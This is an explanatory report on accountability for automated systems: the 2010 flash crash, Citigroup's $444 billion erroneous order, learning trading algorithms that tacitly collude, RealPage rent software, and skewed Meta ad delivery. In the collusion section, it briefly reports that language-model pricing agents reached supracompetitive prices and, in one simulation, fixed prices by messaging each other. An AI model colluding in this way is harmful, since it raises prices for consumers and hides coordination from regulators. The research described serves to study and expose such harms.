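The staff put the fund's sale at the start of the chain of events. Waddell & Reed said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the E-Mini that day and had not intended to disrupt the market, CNNMoney reported. The official figures partly support the company. In the 13 minutes before the pause, investors who were reducing their positions, rather than trading in and out, sold over 80,000 contracts net, and the program accounted for 35,000 of these, less than half. But investors who were building positions bought only about 50,000. Without the program, buying would have exceeded selling if these investors had still bought as much at a higher price.

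Themis Trading blamed the high-frequency traders rather than the order, arguing that the traders' reselling made the program run so fast. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined this in *The Flash Crash* (2017), using records of every E-Mini trade from 3 to 6 May that identified the account on each side. Among the more than 15,000 accounts that traded, they looked for those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding very little. They classified the 16 most active of these as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers.

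Kirilenko and colleagues measured the second-by-second relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and the price on the three days before the crash, and found that it did not change significantly while the price was falling. Panic among these traders should have disrupted that relationship. The market makers' behaviour did change. The two groups' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, a small fraction of the 75,000 in the sell order. On this evidence, the high-frequency traders behaved much as usual, and had never been willing to hold enough contracts to cushion such a sale.

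That does not entirely clear high-frequency traders of responsibility. On the three calmer days, they made about 34% of the purchases that accepted a seller's posted price, but nearly 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose. They appeared to be buying just before slower traders did. They also sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, when the market was least able to absorb them.

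The study is not an independent check on the official account, because the staff relied partly on an early version of it and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Kirilenko and colleagues also mention rival explanations. The data firm Nanex argued that the fund's program only waited for buyers and never sold at whatever price was on offer. Menkveld and Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that about half of its orders were market orders, which do sell at whatever price is on offer. They suspected instead that the usual link between the E-Mini and a fund tracking the same index had broken down.

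In 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-Minis from home. Sarao had engaged in spoofing, which means placing large orders to move the price and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. American authorities said that his fake orders had helped to start the 2010 crash. The official reconstruction from 2010 does not list spoofing as a cause. Both accounts could be true, since a large fake sell order may scare off buyers whom a genuine seller needs. Sarao later admitted to spoofing, but his admission does not establish how much of the crash he caused.

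### Who paid for the flash crash

Prosecutors initially charged Sarao with 22 counts carrying a maximum of 380 years in prison. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, agreed to forfeit almost $13 million and spent four months in a London jail. In 2020 a judge in Chicago added a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*. Prosecutors had asked her not to give him more jail time, because he had helped them build other cases and had an Asperger's diagnosis. A probation officer warned that American authorities might not be able to enforce the detention in Britain.

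Waddell & Reed does not appear to have been penalised for the sale. According to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), officials would not say whether the company was under investigation. The same article names Barclays Capital as the supplier of the program, while Waddell & Reed chose its settings.

The difference in treatment makes sense as criminal law, because Sarao placed orders he meant to cancel, while the fund meant to sell every contract. Selling too fast at a bad price is not normally an offence. But this left nobody accountable for the settings, which affected far more people than the fund's own investors. The fund did bear some of the cost, because it sold almost half its contracts while the price was collapsing.

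Other investors lost money too, including some who had left standing instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from normal. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who sold it for $18 did not. Such cases were a small part of the market, since over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. sold at prices within 10% of their earlier price.

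### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

In 2022, on a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm needed to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand and typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 different shares worth $444 billion, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

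The trader checked the size of the order in a field that relied on an outside data feed. The feed was down, so the system valued each unit at −1 and displayed a total of −58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader saw the expected number in this one and clicked "Execute".

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, 18 at a time. Most were soft blocks, which a trader could override without reading them. One of these, at the bottom of the list, applied to any basket worth more than $100 million. Because the price data were missing, its message showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

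The FCA, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, gives the following figures for what happened to the order.

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by the firm's controls | $255 billion |
| Passed to the execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, orders worth $196 billion reached the algorithm. The algorithm was supposed to sell the shares in portions over the rest of the day. Its own limits suspended 242 of the 284 orders it received. The suspended orders were worth $163 billion, which on the PRA's figures left about $33 billion that the algorithm could still sell.

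One of those limits stopped the sale of a share once its price had moved 15%, but it suspended only eight of the orders. Staff had raised the limit from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the incident.

Staff were also supposed to be monitoring the algorithm. The staff on the desk that normally did this were on leave, and the colleague covering for them did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. While the algorithm was selling, staff on the covering desk searched the newswires for the reason European shares were falling. Software used by a second monitoring team filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31 a.m. and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

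The trader had found the mistake at 9:07, after seeing on another screen that the desk's position was wrong and rapidly getting worse. It took several attempts to cancel the order, which stopped at 9:10:30. In about 14 minutes the algorithm had sold 24 times the intended amount. Both regulators say the sale coincided with a brief fall in some European share indices, but neither says it caused the fall.

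### The trader's error and the algorithm's part

The trader typed a number into the wrong field, checked it against the wrong figure and dismissed a list of warnings. Designers of order screens should expect the first mistake sooner or later. The way the bank had set up its systems made the other two easier. In an earlier incident, in November 2020, a trader had closed a similar pop-up and explained that it appeared often.

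In 2022, the algorithm quickly carried out a wrong order. A broker asked by telephone to sell $189 billion of European shares before the end of the day would certainly ask whether the client was sure. The algorithm had rules about how to sell and a few limits on individual orders, but it did not check whether the trading desk could plausibly want to sell a basket that large. The 2010 program's order was the right size, but the program sold at a dangerous pace.

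The simplest missing safeguard was a hard block on the total value of a basket, meaning a limit that a trader cannot override. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one for about nine years. The London desk had a hard block on the value of each share within a basket, but the firm had set it at $2 billion and lowered it to $250 million only afterwards. DeBardeleben's proposal for a separate gate to hold back sensitive actions would have required something similar.

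The bank had plenty of warning. In May 2018 one of its desks bought two million shares for a client without completing the matching sale, and lost $2.7 million. In May 2021 a software bug disabled a check for duplicate orders, and the bank's systems generated more than a million orders for a single share, at about 600 a second. Internal auditors reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode soft blocks, and warned that this could lead to erroneous orders and disrupt the market. The PRA repeatedly raised concerns about the bank's controls from 2018 onwards, though it accepted that by the end of May 2022 the bank had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reviewers had identified.

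In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Each regulator reduced its fine by 30% because the firm agreed to settle. Neither regulator named the trader or announced a penalty against them, and it is unclear what consequences the bank imposed. British regulators can also pursue senior managers personally, but they do not appear to have done so in this case.

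### What the rules require of a firm

Regulators first responded to the flash crash by changing the exchanges' trading rules. In June 2010 they began testing circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. They later replaced these with permanent price bands. These measures limit the damage from any cause, including a program with bad settings, but do not require anyone to explain the settings.

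The financial news service Opalesque reported a proposal to make whoever sets an algorithm in motion fully liable for the harm it causes. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, asked whether brokers should have to apply price or volume limits when they use algorithms for large orders. The main thing missing from the selling program on 6 May 2010 was a minimum price, which a price limit would have supplied.

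The United States adopted only part of this. In November 2010 the SEC required brokers with direct access to share exchanges to check orders against preset limits before sending them, but the rule does not cover the E-Mini, which is a futures contract. In its 2013 *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, the CFTC considered price limits, maximum order sizes and supervision of trading systems. It proposed detailed duties for trading firms in 2015, but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. Regulators' caution may have been partly because the programs are useful. SEC staff (2020) concluded that algorithmic trading had improved share markets in normal conditions, though studies had found that some kinds may make periods of stress worse.

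The European Union went further with MiFID II, a law on financial markets that took effect in January 2018. Britain was still a member then and kept the rules on algorithmic trading after it left. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's version, a firm must test and monitor its trading systems, keep them within suitable limits, and prevent them from sending erroneous orders or working in a way that may contribute to a disorderly market. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but had not followed an order through all of them, a test that might have revealed the gaps. Testing is even harder for trading programs that learn their own rules.

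The PRA can hold a firm responsible for its controls even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It dated Citigroup's breaches from April 2018, four years before the $444 billion order, and did not have to prove that the sale had moved the market. Showing that the algorithm had worked as designed would not have helped the firm.

If similar rules had applied in Chicago in 2010, Barclays would probably have had to explain why its menu let a client sell $4.1 billion of futures with no minimum price. The fund that chose the setting would be harder to hold accountable, because the rules are aimed mainly at firms that run trading systems and may not cover a client who merely picks an option. The duty is also narrower than full liability. A firm with good controls owes no fine even if its program does damage, and any fine goes to the state rather than to investors who sold at the lowest prices.

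## Trading and pricing algorithms that collude without agreeing

Investigators of the 2010 and 2022 sales could point to a dangerous setting, a missing limit and, in one case, a typing error. Harm is harder to trace when several firms each run a program that looks sensible on its own, but the programs together keep prices away from competitive levels.

**Tacit collusion** means that rivals keep their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may do this for years. Either could win customers by cutting its price, but neither does, because the other would see the cut and match it within the hour. Drivers pay about what they would if the owners had met and fixed the price.

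Two petrol station owners break the law if they meet to agree on a high price, but not if they arrive at it just by watching each other's prices. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and European law bans agreements and "concerted practices". A plaintiff who shows only that two stations charge the same high price has proved none of these. One reason for the rule is that a court would struggle to say what the owners should do instead. It could hardly order them to ignore each other's prices, and judges do not want to set petrol prices themselves.

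The other, practical reason is that people find it hard to keep up collusion without talking, so enforcers look for messages, meetings or other signs of shared intent. Software may not have this difficulty. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, argue that current law leaves this kind of collusion largely unaddressed. They built a simulated market to test whether it can happen in securities trading.

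### How Q-learning works

Their traders use **Q-learning**, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation, or state, that it may face and a column for each action it can take. Each cell holds an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total discounted profit from taking that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each action, the program updates one cell:

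new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + γ × best Q in the next state)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the latest result, and γ is the discount factor. Dou and colleagues mostly set α at 0.01 and γ at 0.95. Suppose the table gives an order a value of 1,000. The program places the order, earns 60 and arrives in a state whose best action is also worth 1,000. The new evidence is 60 + 0.95 × 1,000, or 1,010, so the program changes the cell to 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,010, or 1,000.1. The program learns slowly because each result changes the estimate so little.

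The program usually takes the action with the highest Q-value in its current state. Sometimes it picks an action at random, in case the table is wrong, but it does this less often as training goes on. The table doesn't refer to rival firms, which affect the program only through the profits it earns and the states it encounters.

### The simulated market

The main version of the market has two such traders. In each round they trade a new asset that expires at the end of the round, like an option on its last day, and both know exactly what it will be worth. Three other groups take part:

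- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- "Information-insensitive" investors buy more when the price drops below its usual level and sell when it rises above it, without asking why it moved.
- A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders of the two traders and the noise traders, which it cannot tell apart.

A trader's reward is its profit, which is the difference between the asset's value and its price, multiplied by the quantity it bought. It chooses from 15 order sizes based on the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. It has no information about how the market sets prices or whom it is trading against.

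Buying more of an undervalued asset moves its price closer to the true value, which shrinks the profit on each unit for both traders. For a small example using the paper's formulas without noise, suppose that the asset is worth 1 more than usual and that every 500 units bought raise the price by 1, which is roughly the paper's baseline.

| Behaviour | Units each trader buys | Price rise | Profit for each |
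|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 |
| Full collusion | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 |
| One trader breaks ranks | 187.5 and 125 | 0.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Both traders earn more if both hold back, but each earns even more by buying heavily while the other holds back. Self-interest should therefore lead them to the first row.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion as (π − πᴺ) ÷ (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the traders' actual profit, πᴺ is their profit under competition and πᴹ is what a perfect cartel would earn. The measure is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, it averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 simulations, but profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. Even a perfect cartel would earn only 12.5% more than competing traders in this setting, and three quarters of that is a little over 9%.

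The collusion also makes prices less accurate. In the example, the price should rise by 1 to match the asset's extra value, but it rises by 0.67 under competition and by only 0.50 under full collusion. In the simulations, more collusion went with less informative prices, larger pricing errors and a market that absorbed orders less easily.

### Punishing a rival through the price

In the low-noise market, the traders came to behave as if they had agreed on a rule. If the last price had moved only moderately, both held back. If it had moved too far, both traded aggressively for a round or two, then held back again. Economists call this a **price-trigger strategy**. Edward Green and Robert Porter described it in 1984 for firms that can see the market price but not each other's output.

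The threat of punishment works if a trader would lose more from it than it would gain by ceasing to collude. In the table, a trader that stops colluding gains 7.8 once, then loses 6.9 in each later round of competition. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, one round of competition costs the trader only 6.6, so at least two rounds, which together cost 12.9, are needed to deter it.

Q-learning programs cannot reason this way, because they have no model of a rival. Dou and colleagues explain the result by the order in which the estimates change. Early in training, when the programs act largely at random, trading aggressively earns more on average, so the tables favour it in every state. As random moves become rarer, both programs trade aggressively, prices move a lot, and profits fall. The estimates for the states that follow a large price move then fall too.

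Occasionally a price moves only moderately. Trading hard in that state leads immediately back to the poor one, so the estimated value of trading hard there keeps falling until it is lower than the estimate for holding back. Both programs then switch to holding back, which makes the next price move moderate too, and the pattern repeats. After a large price move, trading hard still has the highest estimate in the table, and this leftover habit acts as a punishment.

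Three tests support this account. When Dou and colleagues disturbed the price very slightly, the trained programs did not react. Three larger disturbances of quite different sizes all set off about the same burst of aggressive trading. When they forced one trader to trade more aggressively for a round, it gained at the other's expense, and in the next round both traded aggressively and lost. When they removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the extra profit fell to zero.

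These programs can learn to avoid a rival's reaction because it comes in the next round, at 95% of its full weight, whereas a fine takes years to arrive.

### Learning the same mistake

The price trigger disappears when noise is high, because a trader can then infer little from the price about what the other did. It also disappears when there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then mostly tries to infer the asset's true value from the orders, so the traders have to trade less aggressively to hide what they know, and noise dominates the price again.

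The traders still made extra profits in these markets, but for a different reason. When noise suddenly moves the price against a trader, the trader loses more on a larger order. A move of 5 costs 500 on an order of 100 units and 1,000 on an order of 200.

Suppose that holding back has a Q-value of 1,000 and trading hard has a correct Q-value of 1,005. A loss of 1,000 on a large order cuts the estimate for trading hard to 994.5. The program then holds back, and because it now rarely picks actions at random, the low estimate stays. A lucky gain of 1,100 would have raised the estimate to 1,015.5, but the program would then have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect on the estimate. As a result, both programs trade too cautiously, and each makes more money because the other does so.

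Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the price-trigger kind collusion through "artificial intelligence". The same forced-deviation test distinguishes the two. In the noisy market, the trader forced to trade more aggressively again gained at its rival's expense, but the rival did not react, and the first trader went back to its old orders. Neither program learned that deviating would be profitable.

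In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues treat a low learning rate (α) as a sign of a more capable program, because the program averages over more experience and bad luck distorts its estimates less. In the noisy market, a trader has a strong reason to use a low α if its rival uses a high one. But when both used a very low α, they earned much less than when both used a higher one. Programs that could adjust their own α settled on less capable learning. This is one of the few cases in which a firm may harm outsiders and make more money by carelessly running a mediocre program.

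The traders' profits came from other market participants' losses. In the low-noise market, each of the two traders earned about 54 a round, and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. Most of that loss would have occurred under competition too. If collusion raised profits by 10%, it accounts for about 10 of the 108. With high noise, the two traders earned about the same, but the investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20.

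### Whether "collusion" is the right word

In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the 44-page Wharton paper. He defines colluding as having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and asks how that is possible when the paper's abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

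Dou and colleagues instead define the term by behaviour. Traders must earn profits above the competitive level, and each must be able to gain briefly by deviating at the others' expense. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" in much this way. But Brown is right about the everyday meaning, and the difference matters because readers who see "collusion" will assume that somebody broke the law.

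His objection is stronger against the learning bias than against the price trigger. With a price trigger, each program's behaviour deters the other from competing, as threats do in a human cartel. The learning bias involves no deterrence, only two programs making the same mistake. Dou and colleagues concede that earlier researchers might not have called this collusion, and reply that it does similar harm. That harm gives regulators a reason to care, but it is a poor basis for blaming a firm whose only fault was to run an overly cautious program.

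### From simulations to real markets

The simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds before the traders' behaviour settled. At one round a second during American trading hours, 20 million rounds would take more than three years and 50 billion more than 8,000. At a thousand rounds a second, 20 million would take less than a day and 50 billion more than eight years.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, his workshop slides on the paper, Hao Yang asks whether real traders train their programs for anything like that long. Learning in a live market is costly, conditions vary widely between episodes, and there may be too few observations to train a program properly. He also doubts that a program whose behaviour matches the theory has truly learned the strategy, though that matters less to the investors who lose money.

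Firms could avoid the cost by training offline, in a simulator. But the price trigger arose because two programs learned together in one market, and a firm that trains alone has to guess how its rivals behave. It is a separate question whether two programs trained apart would fall into the same pattern when they met. Most of the simulated traders used identical learning rules and settings. Collusion survived when the settings differed, but generally weakened with more traders. Dou and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept. They say that by July 2025 the *American Economic Review* had asked them to revise and resubmit it. The paper gives no evidence that any real trading firm's software colludes.

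The evidence is better for goods than for financial assets. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published the best-known experiment of this kind, in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. After one program cut its price, prices stayed low for a period and then gradually rose again. The market was simpler than the financial one because it had no random shocks and each program could see the other's price directly, which makes it a fair model of two online shops or two petrol stations.

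Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how each station set its prices, such as more frequent price changes. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In markets with only two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it.

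This pattern fits tacit collusion. It is hard to explain by better demand prediction alone, since a station with no rivals should have gained from that too. But the economists could not inspect the software, so they could not show whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or whether a common supplier had contributed.

Newer pricing agents may not need millions of rounds. In a 2024 paper, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on large language models set prices in a simulated market, and the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A court can read those instructions, unlike a table of Q-values. Language-model agents in a simulated shop have also fixed prices by writing to each other, which is much closer to an ordinary cartel.

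### RealPage and the pooling of rents

The largest legal dispute over pricing software involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage for running an unlawful scheme to reduce competition among landlords, and for monopolising the market for such software. Nobody claims that the software learned to collude on its own.

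According to the Justice Department's complaint, as quoted by Common Dreams, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage confidential information about their rents and lease terms, which RealPage used to train and run software that recommended rents and other terms to each of them. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* reports that the department also alleged that the software had features that limited rent decreases, and that RealPage hosted meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

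Confidential data matter because advertised rents can leave out discounts. A landlord who advertises a flat at $2,000 a month and offers one month free charges about $1,833 a month over a one-year lease. A rival who sees only the advertisement cannot respond to the discount. Secret discounts are a classic way for competition to start among firms that would rather avoid it, and pooled records of signed leases reveal those discounts. One of the Department of Justice's judgments on rental pricing treats signed rents, discounts, vacancies and the number of visitors to a property as competitively sensitive.

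RealPage did not dictate rents, because landlords could reject its recommendations. However, its software could also accept them automatically. A landlord who leaves that feature on decides once to use it, instead of deciding whether to accept the recommendation for each flat.

In November 2025 RealPage and the Department of Justice proposed a settlement that would stop landlords from using the software to track one another's moves through confidential data, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press. According to *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, the terms allow the software to use only the landlord's own data and public information when it recommends a rent. Some of the data used to train the software must be at least a year old.

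RealPage's software may no longer accept recommendations automatically unless a user chooses this, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent*. RealPage must also accept a monitor, but it pays no penalty. ProPublica reported that the company agreed to stop surveying the market for confidential information. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it also agreed to help the government's case against property managers that used the software.

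Critics of RealPage and lawyers who advise landlords seem to agree that the settlement changes little. One critic quoted by Common Dreams called it "lipstick on a pig" and said fixing prices with public data was still price fixing. *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, by the law firm Taft, says landlords can carry on mostly as before.

The simulations give the critics some support, although the simulated market was very different from the rental market. Dou and colleagues stopped the price-trigger collusion by hiding the previous price from the programs, but everybody in the market could see that price. The settlement ends access to secret discounts, which should make coordination harder, but it still lets RealPage's software use advertised rents, the kind of information that the learning programs needed for price-trigger collusion in the experiments.

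Greystar and other large landlords also settled with the Justice Department, according to MassLandlords' *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*. A federal judge issued a final consent judgment for another landlord, LivCor, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). Greystar and others separately agreed to pay tenants who had brought a class action in Tennessee. The federal settlement with RealPage did not end that case or the lawsuits by state attorneys general.

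New York and California both changed their laws in 2025. New York barred landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that combines information from several owners. California's law covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also reduces the detail a plaintiff needs to start a case. Both laws target software that competitors share, so neither clearly covers two firms that each train their own program.

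### Who could be sued

A court can examine the contracts RealPage's customers signed, the data they supplied, and what they knew, or could have asked, about how the company used it. Two Q-learning trading algorithms leave no comparable evidence, because their owners may never have heard of each other.

In a third, intermediate case, competitors buy the same program but share no confidential data. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues compares the use of similar underlying models to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which a common supplier is the hub and its competing customers are the spokes. American courts usually also look for evidence of a rim, meaning some understanding among the customers themselves. Buying popular software is much weaker evidence of such an understanding than the Supreme Court had in a 1939 case, in which a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film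 distributors in a letter that named them all. The Court inferred an agreement among the distributors because each knew that the others had received the letter.

| Situation | Possible defendants | What a plaintiff would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm trains its own program | The firms | An agreement, although the programs needed none |
| Competitors buy the same program | The supplier and its customers | That the customers knew of each other's use and counted on it |
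| Competitors pool confidential data | The supplier and its customers | That they agreed to share the data or follow the prices, and usually that this reduced competition |

The last row includes the word "usually" because American courts treat two kinds of agreement differently. If competitors agree on a price, courts condemn the agreement without asking about its effects. If they agree only to exchange information, courts weigh the harm against any benefits, which takes expert evidence and often years. The judge in the Tennessee class action chose the second approach. To collect damages, tenants must also show that they paid more than they would have under competition.

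In the case in the first row, a plaintiff would have almost no basis for a claim under present law. Telling a program to maximise profit is a poor ground for holding a firm responsible, because every competitor does that, including those that compete hard. The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has considered a different approach, which Dou and colleagues mention in the same version. The law could define collusion as high prices kept up by a scheme of rewards and punishments, whether or not anybody agreed to it.

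That definition would be hard to apply to two petrol station owners, since nobody can rerun their decisions, but easier to apply to software. A plaintiff's expert could feed the program a rival's price cut, see whether it responds with a burst of low prices, and repeat the test a thousand times, much as Dou and colleagues did. The test would identify price-trigger strategies but miss the shared learning bias, since a program that is merely cautious does not respond when its rival cuts its price.

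## Job and housing advertisements that reached one group and not another

Part of discrimination law judges a practice by its effects, so someone who shows that an advertising system kept housing ads from Black users may not have to show that anybody intended it. By contrast, a plaintiff who accuses two firms of fixing prices has to show an agreement, which two learning programs may never have made.

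Researchers have mostly studied the system that Meta uses to sell advertising on Facebook and Instagram. An employer or landlord first chooses who may see an ad, such as all adults in one state, a step called targeting. Meta's software then selects which of those people see it, a step called delivery, so an ad targeted at everybody can still reach mostly men.

### How the auction picks a winner

Whenever a user has a free advertising slot on the screen, Meta runs an auction among all the ads aimed at that user, including any fraudulent ones. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that ranks the ads:

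total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a given user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The quality score is an estimate of how good the ad's text and image are. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta's software bid for them. If an advertiser pays by the click, the bid multiplied by the action rate is roughly what Meta can expect to earn by showing the ad.

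Suppose that a logging company advertises jobs and bids $1 per click, while a shoe shop bids $2. The numbers are invented.

| Ad and viewer | Bid | Predicted chance of a click | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging job, shown to a man | $1 | 2.0% | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| Logging job, shown to a woman | $1 | 1.5% | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Shoes, shown to either | $2 | 0.85% | 0.005 | 0.022 |

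The job ad wins the man's slot with half the shoe shop's bid because he is more than twice as likely to click on it as on the shoe ad. It loses the woman's slot to the shoe ad. If these were the only two ads, every man would see the job ad and no woman would, even though the women are three quarters as likely as the men to click on it.

In practice, each ad competes with many rivals. If the best rival's total value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.010 to 0.030, the job ad wins 75% of the men's slots and 50% of the women's, so with equal numbers of slots its audience is 60% male. If that range narrows to 0.019 to 0.026, the audience is 86% male. The predictions are the same in both cases, but when rivals' values are close to the job ad's, a modest difference in predicted clicks produces a large difference in who sees the ad.

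Nobody in this example asked for a male audience. The prediction model learned from past clicks, and if more men than women have clicked on ads for logging jobs, an accurate model will reflect that. It can do this without a record of anyone's sex, because the pages people follow and the ads they click on often reveal it. The total value formula has no term for the make-up of the audience.

### The experiment of 2019

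In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues showed that Facebook ads aimed at the same audience can reach different groups. They bought ads as ordinary customers, spending more than $8,500. In the main test they advertised eleven kinds of job, from lawyer to janitor, with links to real vacancies. Each job had five ads, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no people. All 55 ads ran for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Since the ads faced the same competition from other advertisers, differences between their audiences had to come from the ads' content and how Facebook's system handled it.

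Facebook told advertisers how many men and women an ad had reached, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's public voter records, which list it for each voter. They uploaded records for about 900,000 white voters from one group of television market areas and a similar number of Black voters from another group. Facebook reported delivery by market area, so an ad shown in Raleigh had almost certainly gone to a white voter on the list, and one shown in Charlotte to a Black voter. About 10% of the ads reached people outside these areas, whose race the researchers could not infer.

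In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for ads for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi driver ads.

The audiences for housing ads also differed by race. About 27% of the people who saw ads for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for cheap houses to buy. Ali and colleagues ran each housing ad a second time with the races and areas swapped, so that local differences in demand for rentals would not be mistaken for racial ones. An ad that linked to Google and had nothing to do with housing also reached a mostly Black audience, so they measured skew by comparing ads that ran together rather than by comparing each audience with an even split. They caution that their results describe their own ads, and that other ads for logging jobs, for example, may reach different audiences.

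### Whether users' own behaviour explains the skew

The obvious defence is that the system gives people what they want. Ali and colleagues accept that this may be true of some ads. When they advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop, a difference few people would call an injustice.

Two tests count against one version of the defence, which is that users respond differently to an ad and the system follows their responses. In the first, Ali and colleagues ran a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad for six and a half hours, then swapped the pictures. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women shown each ad had reversed, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

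In the second test, the researchers made the pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square while the file still contained the image. When the ads targeted all adults in the United States, those with stereotypically masculine pictures reached an audience about 58% male, compared with 44% for feminine pictures. The results for the invisible and visible versions did not differ detectably. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had probably classified the images and predicted who would like them.

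A broader version of the defence still holds. The software must have learned that pictures of weights appeal to men, most likely from people's past behaviour. But that behaviour was mostly other people's. A woman who would happily work in a forest sees fewer logging jobs because of what women with similar profiles clicked on. She also has little chance of finding out, because she can't look through another user's Facebook feed the way she could buy a newspaper to see the jobs it advertised to men.

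Ad prices can also skew who sees an ad. An earlier study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that an ad for careers in science and technology reached more men than women, even though women were more likely to click on it. They suspected that showing ads to women cost more because more advertisers were competing to reach them. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. A small employer may therefore reach proportionally fewer women just because it has less to spend.

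### The housing charge and the settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged it with discrimination on 28 March 2019. Facebook replied that HUD had no evidence that the company's ad delivery system discriminated. Ali and colleagues published the first version of their paper six days after the charge.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, chose to have a federal court decide the matter. The Justice Department took over the case and sued in June 2022, in its first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. It objected to three practices, according to its *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*. Meta had let advertisers select users by characteristics such as race. It had also offered a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing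 customers, and the department alleged that the tool took race, religion and sex into account. The third practice was the way Meta's own system delivered ads to users.

The U.S. Department of Justice and Meta settled on the day the department sued. Under the department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum. Meta's revenue that year was about $117 billion, or roughly the amount of the penalty every 31 seconds. The penalty went to the government, and the agreement gave nothing to people who had missed housing ads, most of whom could not have known they had missed them.

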